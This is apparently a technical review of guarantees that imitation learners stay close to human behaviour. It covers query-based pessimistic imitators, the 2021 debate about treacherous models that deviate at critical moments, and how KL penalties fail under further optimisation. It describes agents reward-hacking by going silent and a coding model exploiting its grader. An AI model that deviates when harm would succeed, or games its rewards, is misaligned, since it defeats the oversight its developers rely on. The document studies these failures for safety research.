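In the clerk example, if A is the true model and α = 0.05, the imitator pays an invoice itself 50% of the time, and a query leads to payment another 5% of the time. The total of 55% is exactly 1.1 times the clerks' 50%.

Queries can nearly double the probability of a rare bad action. Suppose two models agree that clerks redirect the payment on one invoice in a million, but one model expects clerks to pay nearly all the rest and the other expects them to hold nearly all the rest. The imitator redirects a payment itself with probability one in a million, and queries the clerk about nearly all other invoices. The clerk then redirects one in a million of those, so the total probability is almost two in a million.

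Cohen and colleagues use the same inequality to bound the reverse KL over a whole history.

1. At each step, the ratio P(a)/H(a) is at most 1 + θ, so the average of its logarithm is at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ.
2. Reverse KL adds up along a history. Over t steps it is therefore at most the expected sum of the query probabilities.
3. Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of θ³ to s. The average of θ over t steps cannot exceed the cube root of the average of θ³, which is at most (s/t)^(1/3).
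4. Multiplying by t gives a reverse KL of at most t^(2/3)·s^(1/3).

This is sublinear, so the divergence per step falls towards zero. But the divergence over the whole history may keep growing, because the cubes of the query probabilities can have a finite sum even when the probabilities themselves don't. For example, if the query probability at step k were k^(−0.34), the cubes would add up to about 51 in total, while the probabilities would add up to about 14,000 after a million steps and 1.3 million after a billion. Theorem 1 permits this pattern, so it can't establish a constant limit on the reverse KL.

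One step in the published proof of Theorem 4 is flawed. The theorem covers only histories in which the true model stays in the top set, and it applies this condition to the human's behaviour as well as the imitator's. But when the human makes every decision, every action counts as evidence, so the condition can exclude histories that remain possible for the imitator.

For example, suppose the true model of the clerk pays half the time, a rival model pays 90% of the time, both start with equal weight, and α is 0.001. The imitator can pay twelve invoices in a row without a query, which leaves both weights unchanged. If the clerk had made those payments instead, the true model's weight would have fallen to about 0.0009, removing it from the top set. Under the condition that the true model stays in the top set, this history therefore has zero probability for the clerk but positive probability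 for the imitator, so the reverse KL in Theorem 4 is infinite. The proof needs a lower bound on the human's conditional probability at this point, but uses an upper bound.

The result is easy to repair by leaving the human's distribution unconditioned. The repair uses a second imitator that acts identically to the real one, except that it hands every later decision to the human if the true model ever leaves the top set. The four steps above then apply to this second imitator without any condition, so its reverse KL from ordinary human behaviour is at most t^(2/3)·s^(1/3). The two imitators differ with probability at most α/w. This version's bound is slightly smaller than the published one, but nobody could build the second imitator, since that would require knowing which model is true.

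### How rare must a bad event be?

Theorem 5 compares the imitator with unconditioned human behaviour, so it doesn't have this flaw. Let K = t^(2/3)·s^(1/3), and let p be the probability that B happens within t steps and the true model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

p·e^(−K/p^(1/3)) ≤ H(B),

and the published theorem solves this for p, with a small loss of precision. If H(B) is zero, p must be zero too. However, p = 1 satisfies the inequality whenever H(B) is at least e^(−K), so the theorem limits only events that are rarer than that.

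Suppose there are two possible actions, with w = 0.01, α = 0.001 and t = 100. Then s is 4.8 × 10¹² and K is about 364,000, so Theorem 5 applies only to events with a human probability below roughly e^(−364,000), or 10^(−158,000). If clerks have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something terrible at each step, and B is the event that they do it at all 100 steps, then B has a human probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is still far too high for the theorem to apply.

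Below that threshold, Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound than the general logarithmic bound for reverse KL. If H(B) is e^(−10K), the logarithmic bound is about a tenth, and the Theorem 5 bound is about a tenth cubed, or one in a thousand. But both bounds fall far too slowly to keep the probability of an event under the imitator in proportion to its probability under the human.

A simple calculation gives a much tighter bound for short histories. Since θ is at most 1, the ratio is at most 2 at each step and at most 2^t over t steps. Cohen and colleagues don't state this bound, but it follows from their per-step inequality. For t = 100, the bound is about 10³⁰, so the event with human probability 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰. With these values of w and α, Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound only after about 14 trillion steps.

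The published theorem is so weak because Theorem 1 limits the number of queries only on average over histories. The proof therefore has to allow for a very rare event consisting entirely of histories with unusually many queries.

None of these limits covers the possibility that the true model leaves the top set. Including it gives

P(B) ≤ p + α/w,

where p is the limit from Theorem 5 or the simple bound. In this example α/w is 0.1, so the overall guarantee allows a 10% chance of something no human would ever do. The online imitator therefore excludes impossible events only with high probability. Its guarantee is *seldom*, with ε = α/w, rather than *never*.

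Reducing this allowance weakens the theorems in other ways. The last column of the table shows how long the imitator must run before Theorem 1 rules out a query at every step.

| α, with w = 0.01 | Allowance α/w | Theorem 5 applies below (t = 100) | Steps before Theorem 1 limits queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | e^(−364,000) | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | e^(−36 million) | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | e^(−36 billion) | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

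At a million invoices a year, the top row corresponds to 4.8 million years. The actual number of queries can be far lower. In the travel agency experiment, the imitator needed only about 487 queries, even though s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weights. Cohen and colleagues say that they derived their bound indirectly and don't know whether its dependence on α can be improved.

### Stretches without queries

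The guarantee is much stronger when the imitator acts alone. The true model's weight doesn't change between queries, so if it is in the top set at the start of a stretch without queries, it stays there. The imitator's own probability for each action is at most the human's, and multiplying over the steps gives the same result for any sequence of actions. Therefore

P(B happens with no queries) ≤ H(B) + α/w.

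This is a hockey-stick bound with γ = 1, and it doesn't depend on the length of the stretch. It limits the chance that the imitator both makes no queries and causes B, so if stretches without queries are rare, B could be more common within them than it is for people.

The same reasoning covers stretches with a few queries. Suppose the query probabilities along a history add up to at most c. The product of the factors 1 + θ is then at most e^c, and

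P(B happens and the query probabilities total at most c) ≤ e^c·H(B) + α/w.

A developer could use this to get a guarantee for every event, because the imitator calculates θ before each step. The system would keep a running total of θ, and if the next step would take the total past c, it would hand that decision and all later ones to the human. With c = 0.69, no event would become more than twice as likely as it is for people, apart from the allowance of α/w. Cohen and colleagues don't propose this rule, but it follows from their per-step inequality and Theorem 2.

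The drawback is that the imitator might soon have to stop. In the travel agency runs, the query probabilities must have added up to about 487 on average, since each one is the expected number of queries at its step. The human could make every decision during early training without adding to the total, because steps on which the human always acts don't change the ratio. After that, the remaining query probabilities would have to add up to a small number, which Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee.

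### The 2021 argument about query cost

Michael Cohen announced the early version in February 2021 in the online post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't select a system with harmful goals of its own. Here the danger is a demonstrator model that predicts the human correctly until a harmful action would succeed, then predicts that action. If the true model is also in the top set and gives the action zero probability, the imitator itself will not take it. One long exchange in the comments was about how many queries this protection would require.

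Paul Christiano described a difficult case with N decisions and N models, only one of which is correct. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single wrong model disagrees and the rest are right. One model therefore disagrees with all the others on every decision, and the learner has to query all N times because it can't tell whether that model is the correct one. If the models have equal prior weights w, N is 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably less than 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a real person.

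Cohen agreed that the number of queries in the worst case is at least proportional to 1/w, and that the proven bound is worse. When α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows as 1/w⁴. But Cohen thought the worst case was "pretty preposterous" in the real world. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would probably have predicted something else. If each observation removes a constant fraction of the competing models, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

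The published paper similarly suggests that a developer could have the human make the first N decisions and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior, which would often increase w enormously. Cohen and colleagues note that this barely helps if the wrong models each disagree with the human at a different step, as they do in Christiano's example.

Christiano replied that harmful models selected for competence would make very few early mistakes. The fast phase would then end with the true model competing against models that predict people equally well and differ from it only at critical moments. Cohen expected many of these models to deviate at the same especially valuable moments, so that one query would expose them together. Christiano objected that a competent model would do better to deviate at a time when a query was not so widely expected.

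### Kosoy's bound and the 2¹⁰⁰ problem

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method in which the number of queries depends on the total prior weight of harmful models. The sketch assumes two actions, deterministic models and a known lower bound w on the true model's prior weight. It also assumes that harmful models have a total prior weight of at most m, that predictions would be safe without them, and that querying never makes a safe situation unsafe.

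At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than m, or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise it queries. With a lead of more than m, removing all the harmful models wouldn't change the choice.

While the total surviving weight is much larger than m, a query happens only when the two sides are almost equal, so each one removes about half of the weight. This takes roughly log(1/m) queries. After that, each query removes at least one model, and each surviving model has a weight of at least w, so there can be only about m/w more. The total is on the order of

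log(1/m) + m/w.

With m = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻⁶, this is a little over a hundred queries, compared with about a million for 1/w. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for this kind of predictor and a deterministic human. For humans who act partly at random, he expected about (m/w)² queries, because a harmful model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious mistake. Cohen liked the argument but was wary of extending it to random behaviour, because probabilities that approach zero can still have an infinite sum. The t^(2/3) bound reflects the same difficulty.

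Christiano then questioned whether m/w is small. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. If realistic models need a trillion bits, Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the true one needed 100 bits more than an effective harmful one. The harmful weight would then be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the true model's weight. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio at least this large, which would make the number of queries hopelessly large.

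Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a harmful one. A harmful model has to predict what the human would do and also compute when to deviate, so the part that predicts the human should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it, and that if Cohen's argument worked, a developer could just use the simplest model. Cohen agreed that this was the most likely situation, and said that work on inner alignment was for the case where it didn't hold.

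This makes the 2¹⁰⁰ problem more serious for the method. Asking for help is most useful when the simplest accurate model is harmful, and that is also when the true model might have very little relative weight.

Cohen also argued that one harmful model with n times the true model's weight would take only one query to interrupt, not n. Christiano replied that if a harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, about 2¹⁰⁰ harmful models should be simpler than the true one, because one can add useless bits to the shorter model. This seems right for a prior over all programs, but it doesn't show that each extra model would cause harm at a different moment.

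If w is extremely small, setting α below it preserves the safety guarantee but requires more queries and computation. A developer with a limited query budget might be tempted to raise α above w, which would remove the guarantee.

### How close can the ratio get to one?

Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within 1 + ε times the human's, and suggested that the number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε. At that rate, reducing the allowed increase from 10% to 0.1% would require at least a hundred times as many queries.

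Cohen doubted that the ratio could be lower, and thought the method could reach it but hadn't proved this. The closest available bound had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on the true model's prior weight. Cohen was 75% confident that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm. When Christiano asked how much data would bring the KL divergence over whole histories down to ε, Cohen replied that no amount of data would bring the proven bound to zero.

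The answer matters for plans that combine many imitated decisions. If a system simulates a thousand human decisions, and each may be 10% more likely than normal to go wrong in the same direction, then all of them going wrong together can be 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as likely as normal.

### Applying the idea to neural networks

Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. In the discussion on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that ordinary neural network training searches locally and returns a model that is easy to find, rather than ranking every model. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their predictions, which would approximate a top set. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to make similar mistakes.

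This objection is serious because the guarantee holds only if the comparison includes the true model, or at least one that is right about the dangerous action. If ten networks all make the same error on an unusual invoice, they will agree and the system will not ask for help. Still, a system that acts only when several networks agree should be safer than one that uses a single network, as long as some of their errors differ.

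Christiano also asked whether it is safe to wait for a human. A payments system can hold an invoice overnight, but a car in traffic may need an answer in less than a second. If many systems relied on the same method, one strange event could also make all of them stop and ask for help at once.

### Later work on asking for help

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reuses the idea of planning for the worst plausible model. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true, though we don't know which. The system would weight each theory by how well it fits the data, and reject an action if the highest probability of harm under any credible theory is too high. The imitator instead uses the lowest plausible probability of an action. The system still needs the true theory to have positive prior weight.

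Other work does not use a prior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and never observes how close it came to disaster. They assume that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They prove that this assumption is not enough in general. In the worst case, any agent whose query rate falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

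Plaut and colleagues get a more positive result when the mentor's possible rules are simple enough. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which roughly means that an adversary can force a learner to make only a limited number of mistakes. Their algorithm's query rate then falls to zero, and so does the gap between its total chance of catastrophe and the mentor's. Because this guarantee is additive and their mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, it doesn't show that an event a person causes one time in a billion would stay that rare.

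When the environment does restart, asking for help can also greatly reduce the data a learner needs. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) studies an expert whose answers are noisy. It proves that in some tasks, a learner that has only recorded demonstrations needs exponentially more data, as the task gets longer, than one that can ask the expert about situations it reaches. In a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, its method performed as well as learners that didn't choose when to ask, with far fewer queries. The limit on the number of queries depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can fit all the earlier situations and still be wrong about a new one.

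## Whether the guarantees survive long action sequences and further optimisation

A deployed imitator makes one decision after another, often in many copies at once, and developers usually train it further to earn a high score. Long sequences of decisions and further training can each turn a small divergence from human behaviour into a large one.

### Whose contexts each divergence averages over

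The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the world responds to the imitator as it would to a person, its responses cancel out and only the actions contribute. This gives the chain rule, with h standing for the history so far:

- KL(H‖P) is the sum over steps of the average of KL(H given h ‖ P given h), with h drawn from human behaviour.
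- KL(P‖H) is the sum over steps of the average of KL(P given h ‖ H given h), with h drawn from the imitator's behaviour.

Suppose clerks skip the check on a new bank account 1% of the time, and the imitator skips it 10% of the time. They act identically after making the check, but after skipping it, the clerks stop the payment 90% of the time and the imitator only 10%, a divergence of 1.76 nats in either direction.

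| | Whether to check | What to do next | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.071 | 1% × 1.76 = 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Reverse KL | 0.144 | 10% × 1.76 = 0.176 | 0.320 |

Forward KL gives little weight to the imitator's bad behaviour after a skipped check, because clerks rarely skip one. If they never did, that behaviour would have no effect on forward KL. Reverse KL weights the behaviour by how often the imitator skips a check, but measuring reverse KL requires knowing what a clerk would do after skipping one.

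An imitator can therefore do well in familiar situations and badly in the ones its own mistakes create. Suppose it has a one-in-100,000 chance of leaving familiar territory at each step, and never returns. Over 10,000 steps, it leaves in about 9.5% of histories and spends about 480 steps outside, averaged over all histories. Foster and colleagues explain that this is why older analyses of behaviour cloning, which measured errors in the expert's situations, found that losses grow with the square of the number of steps.

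Their Hellinger guarantee avoids the problem by covering whole trajectories, so a mistake and everything that follows it are part of the same unlikely trajectory. They also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player at several episode lengths. Longer episodes did not make the imitators worse when total reward was put on a common scale. These tests measured average reward, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

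### Small ratios become large ones

A likelihood-ratio bound on single actions weakens quickly over a sequence of actions, because the ratios multiply. If each action is at most 1.001 times as likely under the imitator as under a person in the same context, a sequence of 10,000 actions can be about 22,000 times as likely.

| Largest ratio per action | 100 actions | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
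|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00001 | 1.001 | 1.11 | 22,000 |
| 1.001 | 1.11 | 22,000 | 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1.1 | 14,000 | 10⁴¹⁴ | 10⁴¹³⁹³ |

An imitator that reaches this limit can look harmless at every step. Suppose clerks flag one invoice in 483 as suspicious, and the imitator flags one in 933. The imitator is only about 1.001 times as likely as a clerk to let any one invoice through. But clerks would let 10,000 invoices in a row through about one time in a billion, and the imitator would do so about one time in 45,000.

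For some events, the ratios don't compound like this. Redirecting a payment takes one action, so if the imitator reaches the same situations as the clerks, it redirects payments at most 1.001 times as often as they do. The ratios compound when a harm requires many particular actions, or when earlier actions lead to situations in which the harm is more likely.

With a hockey-stick bound at each step, the ratios multiply and the allowances add. Over T steps,

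P(A) ≤ γ^T·H(A) + T·δ.

This is because, at each step, the part of the imitator's probability that exceeds γ times the human's is at most δ. Histories that never use this excess satisfy the multiplied ratio bound, and the chance of using it at least once in T steps is at most T·δ. With 10,000 steps and a δ of one in a million, the allowance grows to 1%.

Reverse KL only adds across steps, but the total can still be too large to offer much protection. At 0.001 nats per step, 10,000 steps give 10 nats. An event that people cause in one history out of a billion could then happen in about 52% of the imitator's histories. A claim such as "this system will not embezzle money this year" needs a bound on the whole year's history. An average per decision is not enough unless the developer also fixes the number of decisions.

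A whole-history bound can be stricter than necessary if only the final outcome matters. *Shifted Composition III* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2024) compares two random processes, one of which has an extra error at every step. The random part of the errors partly cancels by the end, so the final positions can be much closer than the full paths. However, a consistent bias, which one would expect from an imitator with a systematic fault, keeps building up.

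### Many copies at once

*Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that Rényi divergences add across independent systems. So if one copy of an imitator satisfies a likelihood-ratio bound with constant C, then m independent copies together satisfy one with constant C^m.

The larger constant matters mainly for harms that need several copies to fail together. The chance that at least one of m copies causes A is at most m·C·H(A), which grows only linearly in m. But suppose each payment needs two approvals, and a clerk approves a fraudulent one with probability 10⁻⁴. Two independent clerks would both approve it with probability 10⁻⁸. With C = 10, two independent copies could both approve it with probability 10⁻⁶, a hundred times as often.

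Copies of the same network may not fail independently. The imitator might always approve one kind of fraudulent invoice, which makes up one in a thousand fraudulent invoices, and reject all the others. Its average error rate is then 10⁻³, which still satisfies the bound with C = 10. But two copies will make the same mistakes, so a second copy's approval adds no protection, and both approve a fraudulent invoice with probability 10⁻³, or 100,000 times as often as two clerks. If copies can also influence each other, a developer should treat all their actions as one long history.

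### An optimiser on top of the imitator

When language model developers train the imitator further by reinforcement learning, they usually apply a penalty proportional to KL(Q‖P), where Q is the optimised policy and P is the original imitator. Software estimates this penalty token by token from the difference in log probabilities, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty keeps Q close to P, but a safety claim requires Q to be close to the human, H.

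Likelihood-ratio bounds multiply when they are chained. For example, if a quantilizer Q samples from a learned imitator P of a human H, with Q(A) ≤ C₂·P(A) and P(A) ≤ C₁·H(A), then Q(A) ≤ C₁·C₂·H(A). Support containment also carries over, because if H(A) is zero then P(A) is zero, and so is Q(A).

An optimised policy that is close in KL divergence to the imitator need not be close to the human, even if the imitator is, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct path is never longer than one through a third point. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (UAI 2025). An equivalent example would be clerks who never redirect a payment, and an imitator and an optimised policy that each redirect one in 2,000.

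- KL(H‖P) is about 0.0005, so the imitator is an excellent fit.
- KL(Q‖P) is zero, so the optimiser hasn't moved at all.
- KL(Q‖H) is infinite.

The example uses forward KL between the human and the imitator and reverse KL between the imitator and the optimiser, as ordinary training does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, with enough demonstrations, a cloned policy has a small forward KL from the expert, under a bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps. An optimiser that stays close to such a clone in reverse KL need not stay close to the expert.

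Further optimisation can make the harm much larger. With a forward KL of 0.001, the imitator may, in 0.1% of histories, do something that no human would do. A reverse-KL budget of 1 nat lets the optimiser raise that rate to 22%, and 7 nats is enough to raise it to 100%.

If both comparisons use reverse KL, events that people never cause still have zero probability, but rare events may not stay rare. For example, suppose people cause an event with probability 10⁻⁹, and each policy may diverge from the one before it by 1 nat.

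| Policy | Reverse KL of 1 nat each time | Max-divergence of 1 nat each time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Imitator | 5.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Optimised policy | 58% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Optimised a second time | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

At 58%, the optimised policy has a reverse KL of about 11.4 nats from the human, although the two budgets add up to only 2. The reason is visible in the identity

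KL(Q‖H) = KL(Q‖P) + Σ Q(x)·ln[P(x)/H(x)].

The last sum averages the imitator's errors over the optimiser's behaviour. A developer who measured those errors only on human or imitator behaviour doesn't know how large they are on other behaviour, which an optimiser will produce if it scores high enough.

If the imitator satisfies P ≤ C·H, however, the last sum is at most ln C. An optimiser kept within a reverse KL of K from the imitator is then within K + ln C of the human, and this requires no ratio bound on the optimiser. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) uses a similar inequality for Rényi divergences, but the separate comparisons need higher orders than the combined one. For example, to bound the order-2 divergence between Q and H, it uses order 3 between Q and P and order 4 between P and H.

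### Repeated rounds of optimisation

Some developers move the reference policy during training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a small reasoning model trained with a weak KL penalty. When progress slowed or test scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes its reference at regular intervals. *DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point.

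Resetting the reference after each round weakens the penalty relative to the original imitator. A round that reaches its optimum multiplies the relative probability of an action by e^(s/λ), where s is the action's score and λ is the penalty weight. After m such rounds the factor is e^(ms/λ), the same as one round with a penalty weight of λ/m. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this equivalence.

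Suppose λ is 1 and a harmful action scores 5 points more than every other action. If the imitator takes it with probability 10⁻⁹, one round of optimisation raises that probability to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Four rounds raise it to 33% and five to 99%, even though each round looks like a modest change from the one before.

### Why simple behaviour is cheap to amplify

A KL penalty can still strongly discourage a behaviour if the imitator gives it almost no probability. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of text that a reward model scored unusually highly. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama 2 chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

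Kwa and colleagues also prove that a penalty can fail badly when a score's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are not very rare). A policy can then reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this failure may not be common yet.

Cohen and colleagues identify a different weakness, in the imitator itself. They consider a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised Bayesian learner that includes every computable model of the human. Each model starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits, and the learner predicts with the weighted average of the models. Their Theorem 1 shows that such a learner can't rule out simple behaviour after something unprecedented happens.

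1. Take any model of the clerks and write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, such as the first invoice in a new currency. After E, the variant predicts whatever actions would earn a nearly maximal score.
2. The variant needs Δ extra bits of code to describe E, the scoring rule and a target for the score, plus a short search program. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
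3. If E has never happened, both models have predicted all the data equally well. No amount of past data has changed their relative weights.
4. The same is true of every model, so when E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the learner's total weight predicts score-maximising behaviour from then on.
5. An optimiser can therefore switch to that behaviour at a total reverse-KL cost of at most Δ·ln 2 nats, however long it continues.

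The published theorem divides by ln 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. This makes the stated limit about twice as large as it should be but doesn't affect the argument. If Δ were 30 bits, the corrected limit would be about 21 nats for the rest of the system's life, or an average of about 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions.

The proof also shows that no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the score-maximising policy as under the imitator. A likelihood-ratio limit of 2^Δ relative to this imitator would therefore also allow the switch. Changing the optimiser's constraint doesn't solve the problem if the imitator assigns too much probability to inhuman behaviour.

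More human data helps very little. The optimiser can imitate until something simple and new happens, and by the chain rule it uses none of its KL budget before then. As data accumulate, the remaining unprecedented events become more complicated, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a round number of steps for the first time is an example of a simple new event, because a short program can describe even an enormous round number.

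The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy is available within a small budget. The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that nearly maximal scores require something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. That assumption is plausible for a capable agent rewarded over a long period in the real world, but much less so for a narrow task with a capped score. Real neural networks also don't consider every possible program, so whether they allow such a policy within a small budget is an empirical question.

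### The teacher who stopped talking

To test this, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in a version that had not been trained to follow instructions. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the KL budget limited how far the teacher could depart from how Mixtral would have continued the conversation.

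The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and with a high penalty the agent learned almost nothing. They then designed a network that enforced a budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with budgets of 20 nats and four with budgets of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

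The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long silent exchange earned steady rewards. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents learned the same strategy less completely. Both groups used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence.

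GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one with less optimisation. Each percentage is how often it chose the named side, with a margin of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

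Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token, but the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token.

They also argue that the agents had moved further from real people than from Mixtral. Ten nats is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This seems reasonable, but nobody measured how often such transcripts occur in Mixtral's training data, where missing text or formatting errors could also produce empty replies.

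The budgets were generous. Even with a perfect copy of the human, 10 nats would allow a one-in-a-billion event in about 52% of conversations, and 20 nats in about 97%. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can push a language model into a simple, repetitive pattern with little divergence. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theorem, which requires the behaviour to be simple because it is optimal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not why silence was simple.

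Later experiments show that a KL penalty can prevent some kinds of cheating, but it often also limits the improvement that training is meant to produce. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit the grader in up to 49.8% of its answers. A strong enough reverse-KL penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) similarly found that often no penalty strength prevented cheating while allowing the intended improvements.

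### Changing the imitator instead of the penalty

Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, optimisation makes only score-maximising actions more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. Suppose clerks never redirect payments, but redirecting has the highest score. With a total-variation limit of 0.01, the optimiser would redirect 1% of payments. Any finite reverse-KL limit relative to the same perfect copy would prevent any redirection.

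Their proposed solution is to replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one. As long as the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of an action, ν(a), is never higher than H(a). Replacing ν with H in the denominator can therefore only lower the divergence:

KL(Q‖H) ≤ KL(Q‖ν).

This is their Theorem 4. A policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the real human. In the earlier identity, C is 1, so the ln C term is zero. The guarantee still fails if the true model drops out of the plausible set, but the developer can make this unlikely in advance.

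This is still only a reverse-KL guarantee. To keep rare events rare, the developer could also limit the optimiser's likelihood ratio. If Q ≤ C·ν, then Q ≤ C·H. Cohen and colleagues don't propose this combination, but it follows from the same inequality.

The pessimistic probabilities usually sum to less than 1, so the optimiser may be unable to act within its KL budget. In the earlier example with two plausible models, they sum to 0.90. An optimiser that always acts would use at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, of its budget on each such decision, so a 10-nat budget would run out after about 95 of them. To stay within it, the optimiser must sometimes refuse to act, and ideally a person would then decide.

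Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for realistic models, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the solution. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the imitator, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people, and that their negative theorem is about an unrealistic learner.

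### Using novelty as a warning

The same breadth of hypotheses that makes the ideal Bayesian imitator unsafe can make an optimiser cautious. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent considers every computable model of its environment. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that its rewards will be −L from then on. Its expected reward falls, and if it falls far enough, a trusted mentor takes over.

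Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimiser never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. Their upper bound on how often the mentor must take over for safety grows in proportion to L. With L at 2³⁰, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, the bound is about 7 trillion takeovers, though the actual number could be far lower.

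This agent isn't computable either, and it can't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. The guarantee prevents it from being the first to achieve any result that a short program can recognise and that requires performance no mentor can match. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor could be unable to stop that successor.

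## Whether human data can establish these guarantees

Suppose a company checks a million of its clerks' past invoices and finds no redirected payment. If the clerks redirect each invoice independently with probability p, the probability of finding none in n invoices is (1−p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. The company can therefore be 95% confident that H(redirect) is below three in a million, but the record does not support a much stronger claim.

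To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the clerks would have to handle three billion invoices without redirecting any, which would take 3,000 years at a million a year. No record can bring it down to zero. Clerks who would redirect one invoice in a billion produce a clean record of a million invoices 99.9% of the time, so the company can't tell them apart from clerks who would never redirect one. Yet under the *never* claim, an imitator can redirect nothing if its clerks would never do so, but can redirect invoices at any rate if they would redirect one in a billion.

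The 3/n rule covers one event, which the company must choose before looking at the data. Covering a million events at once raises the limit to about 17/n. Whole histories are much scarcer than single decisions. If the event is "embezzles at some point during the year", 200 clerk-years without a case show only that the yearly probability is below about 1.5%. The rule also holds only if future invoices resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover a trick that fraudsters invent next year.

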